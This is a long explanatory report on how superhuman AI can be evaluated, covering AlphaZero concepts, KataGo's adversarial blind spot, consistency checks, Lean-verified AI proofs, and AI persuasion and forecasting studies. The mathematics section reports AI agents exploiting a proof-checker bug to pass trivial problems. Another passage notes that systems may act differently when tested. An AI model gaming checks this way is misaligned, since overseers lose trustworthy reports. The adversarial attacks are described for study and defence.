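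To check whether there was anything to find, they first fed positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations varied in. In one late layer the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. The difference does not seem to come from more varied positions, because the raw boards from AlphaZero's games were, if anything, slightly less varied.

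To find individual concepts, they used AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred sequence of moves along with worse alternatives. They looked for a list of weights, v, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the set of activations t moves into the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ is the set at the same point in a worse one. v · z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, so the condition requires the preferred sequence to contain at least as much of the concept at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights compactly describe something AlphaZero seems to play toward. For plans to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

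Schut and colleagues filtered out candidate concepts that were useless or already familiar. They first tested whether each concept could help a much earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions involving the concept. They trained the earlier version on some example positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because these concepts were not clearly easier to describe using AlphaZero's games than using human ones.

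Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
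| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without the pawn move, White would be lost.

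The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for results this uneven. A gain is still likely, but less certain than they suggest. They acknowledge that the sample is tiny and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have tested that explanation. The student network experiment included such a comparison, and the network learned much less from unrelated positions, so the evidence that these concepts can be taught is stronger for networks than for people.

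Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters learned from examples without explanation. The researchers had trouble putting the concepts into words themselves. Someone who hopes to supervise a superhuman system by learning from it could therefore come to agree with it more often and still be unable to say why it was right.

### How human Go changed after AlphaGo

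Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for a decade, and the records of their games go back much further. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the move that the superhuman program KataGo would have chosen, with KataGo simulating 10,000 continuations per move.

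The quality of human Go moves had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016 and similar programs followed. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not previously played in their records. After 2016, this move tended to come earlier in the game. Before then, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on their quality index. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09 points, even though other moves had improved by 0.60.

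The team tested in several ways whether players had just memorised the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players even responded better immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommended line, when a memorised sequence would have been useless. They seem to have learned something general about good play.

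Other studies make it more likely that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of play fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program became available. It then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained the most. Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Access to the program therefore seems to have mattered more than the news that a machine had beaten a champion.

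The history of openings suggests that people understood Go better than Ke Jie thought when he declared, after his defeat, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Beheim examined the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no major new family of openings appeared. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a study that replayed 300 years of human games with a program like AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's more and more often over the centuries, with a steep rise after 2017. People had apparently found some of the same ideas on their own, though the first two moves are where they have had the most time to find them.

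Shin and colleagues' main result depends on KataGo evaluating moves accurately. It is far better than any human on average, but if it has faults, players who learned from similar programs could pick up the same faults, and KataGo would still rate their moves highly.

### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo has at least one serious fault. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds it, and KataGo fails to rescue the group in time. More search does not reliably prevent this, since the attack can succeed even when KataGo runs ten million search steps per move.

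The winning program beats its opponent by exploiting a particular error, even though it does not play Go especially well. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned to exploit the same error and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without using a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Newly trained attackers defeated all three defences. An updated ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and another one to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 56 per cent of games against the version from May, even though KataGo was using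 sixteen times as much search as in the earlier test.

The repairs helped somewhat, since the new attacks won less often than the original attack had against the undefended program. But the new attacks were variations on the same ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that a human could easily handle all of them. The retraining seems to have taught KataGo to deal with particular rings but not the general principle.

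These results also show a limit of Elo ratings. By the Elo formula, a program that wins 65 per cent of its games against KataGo should be about 110 points stronger, but the attacking program is not stronger in any ordinary sense. It wins through one specific weakness in KataGo, which a single number for each player's strength cannot capture.

The KataGo case shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still make errors that people can find and exploit. Such errors could help those who need to test or stop a superhuman system, but they are a problem for those who have to rely on one. It is less clear how far the result applies to superintelligent AI, because the attackers could practise as often as they liked against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. A more general system might detect the trick after losing once.

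### Proving an error without knowing the right answer

KataGo's losses revealed its fault. In many tasks there is no such obvious sign of failure, and a judge weaker than the system has no correct answers to check against. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes checking whether a system's answers contradict each other. If two answers do, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell whether either is right on its own.

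Suppose a system gives a 60 per cent chance that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 50 per cent chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 110. A judge who knows nothing about the event can be certain that the system has made a mistake but can't tell which number is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues write the general rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

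The x's are questions and f(x) is the system's answer to each. P is a relation that a person can confirm between the questions, such as "these two events are opposites". Q is the relation that must then hold between the correct answers, in this case "the probabilities add up to one". If the questions satisfy P but the system's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong.

Researchers first tested for inconsistent judgements in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays at a superhuman level. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In another test, on a position from a master-level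 game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. Stockfish, another chess program, also failed some of these kinds of test.

Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven. When Fluri and colleagues used a program that gradually altered positions to make the contradictions larger, it found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did. As systems improve and errors become rarer, such targeted search may be the only practical way to find them.

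They also tested two language models from 2023 on questions about the future, and counted a contradiction as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example of 60 and 50 per cent is out by 0.1, so it would not count as strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
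| Forecasts for successive years move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Each figure is the percentage of cases with a strong contradiction. The third check covers quantities like the 100-metre world record, which cannot get slower over time. Bayes' rule links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. GPT-4 did better on every check, but only slightly better on the last and most complicated one. Both models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the method does not depend on the model.

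A developer could train a system to pass the checks without making it more reliable. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this by instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong contradictions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent on the first check, but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on the rewording check and from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent on the Bayes' rule check. Fluri and colleagues treat this as only a small piece of evidence, but it resembles KataGo's repair, which dealt with known failures and left similar ones in place.

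Consistency checks can prove that a system is wrong in a particular case, which is valuable when the judge is much weaker than the system, but they cannot prove that it is right. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself, yet it would be useless.

### What games have that most other work lacks

Games give researchers fixed rules, a clear winner and as many trials as they want. General intellectual work lacks these to different degrees.

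The laws of logic and probability apply to economic forecasts as much as to chess, so Fluri and colleagues could use the same method on both. But few real tasks have as many exact rules as chess, and a system could give disastrous advice without breaking any of the rules that do apply.

The lack of a clear winner outside games is more serious. Nobody had to understand KataGo's error to know that it had lost the game. If a superintelligent system made an equally basic mistake in designing a financial system, no final score would reveal it, and its effects might appear only years later, mixed with the effects of other events. Researchers who propose contests between AI systems as general tests do so partly because contests produce a clear winner.

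Developers can still run unlimited trials of anything a system does on a computer. They can copy the system and ask it millions of questions, or let an attacker practise against it for months. But they cannot rerun an election or an epidemic to see whether different advice would have worked better. A general system might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested, which is not a problem with KataGo.

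Mathematics is probably the field most like a game. Its rules are fixed, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, even if no person could have found the proof.

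## AI work on mathematical problems people had not solved

Finding a proof can be far harder than checking one, so people can sometimes judge mathematics they could not have produced. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the factors, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them within an hour.

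Long proofs are harder for people to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were still only 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then announced a project in 2003 to have a computer check every step, and finished it in 2014.

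### What a computer check establishes

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. Most AI work on mathematics now uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft. The larger of Lean's two main parts translates what a person or an AI writes, including shortcuts, into a very simple logical language. The smaller part, the kernel, checks the translation against a few axioms. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however many attempts failed first.

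The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. In Lean it could look like this:

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

In words: for every whole number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Now suppose the author types "implies" (→) in place of the first "and" (∧):

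`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

This requires only a p such that *if* p is larger than n, then both are prime. Zero always works because it is never larger than n, so the requirement that both be prime never applies. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof, but the proof would show nothing about twin primes.

The mistake is easy to spot in a single line but much harder to spot in a statement that depends on hundreds of definitions. An AI trained to pass the check may exploit it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott.

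Lean has also had bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits showed a very short bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the usual protection is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

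### The Navier–Stokes claims

Mathematics tests with known answers are becoming too easy for AI models. Genewein and colleagues list FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, among those that models are quickly saturating. OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems after models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Open problems can be harder than any exam, and some researchers would use open-ended research as a general measure of superintelligence. But open problems have no answer key, so someone has to check every solution.

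The first very famous problem of this kind concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether the equations allow its speed to become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. People were already close to this result. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) relates that, hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started.

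OpenAI wrote its proof in Lean. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built, and it passed. Mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question, and the outside force is a likely reason. The Clay Institute's official description accepts a breakdown under a smooth force, but a fluid that breaks down on its own would be a more striking discovery. No checker can resolve this, because the disagreement is about which statement was worth proving.

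On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims to prove a breakdown with no outside force. It has been checked much less. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement matches the real problem.

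### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

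The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. When Techno-Science published *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Specialists have to check the rest by reading them, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors. An independent group of mathematicians advised the company on how to release the work but has not endorsed the results.

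It is even less clear how the model found them. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can repeat the work with the model. More Lean proofs would not meet his objection, because they would show that the theorems are true but not how much help the model had.

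The share of open problems that the model solves can't be reliably estimated by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9 per cent. One family can cover several problems, and OpenAI left out results that it thought minor. Nobody outside the company knows how hard the 4,000 problems were, either.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any point. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that for the first trillion whole numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is wrong by only 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error stays comparably small however far one counts. The hypothesis itself is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly ½.

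Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced his proof on 20 November in a four-page note. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. He had also tried producing a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it passed 250,000 pages and he judged it unreadable.

Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four the day after Alpöge's announcement:

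| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | They used the one already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | They compared the two with a pair of independent tools, which found no difference |
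| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | They ran several independent checkers, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one |

Sutherland also rebuilt the proof at MIT and found that its five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions added. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the check also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions. The proof also settles one of OpenAI's October claims, that no zero has a real part above ⅞. That claim follows immediately if the relevant zeros all have real part ½, whether or not OpenAI's own argument is sound.

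The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not imply doubt. The theorem is now more secure than most theorems whose long proofs only people have read.

Claude's share of the work is much less well established. Alpöge says that he chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and says that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced" him near the end. He also warns that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved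 Riemann Hypothesis*. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the announcement did not name the version of Claude or make clear how much computing power it used. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Measuring Claude's ability would require knowing what it can do without Alpöge's guidance, and the Lean files do not contain that information.

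It is also uncertain whether the problem was beyond people. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that takes a different route. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and without major gaps. Mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft. If Masullo's proof is correct, the AI-assisted proof came first by only months and is a weaker sign of superhuman ability than it seemed.

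### Too much to read, and too little explained

The mathematician Terence Tao predicted in December 2025 that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years (Live Science, *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*). AI solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Referees, who spent four years on the Kepler conjecture, cannot check proofs at this rate.

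AI can do some of the checking, because it has become good at translating existing proofs into Lean. Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Claude did it in 11 days, as Anthropic describes in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Unchecked proofs may therefore be a temporary problem. But people still have to examine each formal statement, determine whether the result is new and decide whether it matters.

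Understanding the proof will take longer. Buzzard compiled Claude's Fermat code himself, and said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement. Until recently, mathematicians had to follow a proof's reasoning to check it, and usually learned why the result was true. They can now be certain that a proof is correct before anyone has learned this. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

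A formal proof can still help people understand the argument later. While formalising a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the methods in the Riemann proof.

People can safely use a theorem whose proof nobody understands, because they rely only on its statement. They could not rely on an unexplained plan for a power grid in the same way, since no one can write down in Lean everything a grid has to do. Proof checking therefore solves the problem of supervising a stronger system only when people can state the goal of its work exactly.

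Companies also choose which successes to announce. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. Alpöge gave no such figure, and his announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, though he says the timing had no cynical motive. A company cannot get a false theorem past several independent checkers, but by choosing what to announce it can give the public a distorted idea of how often its models succeed.

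A list of open problems chosen in advance by someone outside the company would be a better basis for comparison, especially if every system had the same budget. With a fixed list, failures would count as well as successes, and with equal budgets, a company could not improve its result by quietly spending more. However, each problem would work only once, because later models may have seen a published solution in training.

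### Whether AI can form new concepts

Solving open problems might require only combining existing ideas in new ways. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, which they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mostly from human work, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. If the hypothesis is right, the models can combine those concepts with superhuman speed and memory but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Their fast progress on benchmarks would then be a poor guide to how far they can surpass people.

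The argument behind this comes from a paper about consciousness, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), which holds that nothing physical is a computation in itself. For example, the voltage in a chip varies continuously, and somebody has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Lerchner thinks only a being with experiences can turn the physical world into symbols in this way. Genewein and colleagues report the further conclusion that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts.

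That conclusion needs more support. Even if people have to supply a computer's first symbols, the computer can define new terms from them, and some of those may be more useful than any that people have. AlphaZero started with only a board and the rules, and it developed ideas about chess that world champions had to learn from it. Lerchner's defenders could answer that these are not *basic* concepts, because people had already turned the game into symbols, but then they need to say how to recognise a basic concept. Otherwise, no result could count against the hypothesis.

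The mathematical results so far are mixed evidence for the hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, says that OpenAI's proof of the ⅞ result uses many things people had already toyed with but had not had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This is what the hypothesis predicts. But at first glance, he found the Riemann proof "completely different". According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Only a new type of mathematics would be evidence against the barrier. Alpöge describes an idea from 1969 and a chain of known transformations, which sounds more like a new connection. Mathematicians will have to read the proof to find out, and also work out which new ideas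 were Claude's.

Mathematics may be an easy case, since mathematicians define new concepts in terms of old ones. The hypothesis is mainly about concepts that people draw from the physical world. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Nobody has run this experiment, so their answer is a guess.

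Demis Hassabis has proposed an easier version, which is to give an AI only what Einstein knew and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The AI would have Riemann's geometry of curved spaces and the observation that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but it would have to come up with the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Physicists could judge the attempt at once because they already know the answer, whereas a new theory may take decades to test.

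If a system passed, it would be hard to maintain that models can only rearrange the concepts in their training data. A failure would be less informative, because much less text survives from before 1915 than exists today, and the model might be too weak. Researchers would also have to remove every later hint, including modern introductions to old books, and word the question carefully. Even asking for a better theory of gravity would reveal that Newton's theory needed replacing, and seeing that was part of Einstein's achievement.

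The barrier might not prevent superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of AIs could go far beyond human level even if no single system did. They also suggest that AI could get past the barrier by forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them in the physical world. The speed of experiments might then limit progress, because faster computers do not speed up chemical reactions or the growth of organisms.

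## AI against the best human persuaders and forecasters

Persuasion and forecasting lack the fixed rules of Go or mathematics, but researchers can measure success at either without expert judges. They can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation, or wait to see whether a predicted event happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Both predictions would still hold if AI tied with trained people or narrowly beat them.

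### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people who had proven skill at persuasion. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations with AI models or with 295 human persuaders.

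In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. Software randomly assigned each participant to a person or a model, without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

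The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for a £1,000 prize on top of a bonus for each conversation. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool and tried again. The tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

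| Persuader | Number | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best online workers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | About 12.9 points |

Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. The human groups do not seem to have included any exceptional persuaders. In the first two experiments, only 3 of 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average by more than a standard margin of error, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

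Coaching improved the debaters' results by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Go players improved noticeably after AlphaGo, but they had years to study superhuman programs, so eight hours of coaching is a weak test of what people could learn from a stronger persuader.

In the second experiment, the AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the most informative part, the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more such claims changed more minds.

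The AI therefore seems to have won by saying more, rather than by arguing better than the best people. The handicap changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. But a general-purpose chatbot can match elite debaters even at their own pace. Being able to do more was enough for it to win clearly, even though a person might have been able to produce any single one of its messages.

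The experiment measured how much people changed their views, not whether their new views were closer to the truth. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that the partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). If people judge an AI's advice by how convincing its explanation is, they may accept bad advice about as readily as good advice.

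### Donations, and what lasted

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

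In September 2026 the team recontacted participants from all four experiments. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

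The experiments used typed conversation between strangers, which suits a chatbot. Canvassers usually work face to face, where rapport may count for more. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages, so nobody could paste in prepared passages. The participants were paid survey-takers who had agreed to sit through the conversation. Salespeople, politicians or a participant's own friends might have done better than the human persuaders in the study.

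None of the four experiments tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an action, and few people who give a few pence to a children's charity would say they had acted against their own interest. A direct test could offer participants two payments, have persuaders argue for the smaller one, and count how many people take it. Without such a test, the prediction has not been refuted, but the broader idea that trained people can match AI at persuasion looks wrong for typed conversation.

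### How the Brier score works

Most comparisons of forecasters on yes-or-no questions use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.16. If it does not happen, the 90 per cent forecast scores 0.81 and the 60 per cent forecast scores 0.36. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

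Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who gives 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90 per cent can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Any other forecast also does worse than 70 per cent on average.

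Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so figures from different studies are easy to confuse. The 2016 draft of Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses the doubled scale for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. At the end of the first year, the project's best participants, whom it called "superforecasters", had a score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other forecasters. On the scale used here, those scores are 0.125 and 0.185.

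Once the outcome is known, anyone can score a forecast without an expert judge, even if the system reached it by reasoning that no person can follow. The answers to forecasting questions also cannot be in the system's training data, since nobody knows them yet. Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting website and tournaments, gives this as a reason to prefer such questions to ordinary benchmarks. It adds that forecasting will not saturate, because its staff can keep writing harder questions.

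### AI in forecasting contests

Researchers had reasons to expect machines to struggle with geopolitical forecasting. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, calls geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events to compare a new one with. Language models avoid part of this difficulty by reading the news as people do.

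On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring cup, people came first and second and an AI came third.

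Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Most of the ability may come from the commercial language models that everyone uses. Luck may also have had a lot to do with the order at the top, since a cup has only about fifty questions. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup also gives the most points to those who stay closest to the answer for longest, which favours a program that can check the news day and night.

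Metaculus has run a more careful comparison, which it describes in *FutureEval Spring Results*. Ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 questions between January and April 2026. The ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions answered the same 99, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined each group's answers into one team forecast, mostly by taking the median, and compared the teams with a logarithmic score. For an event that happens, it is

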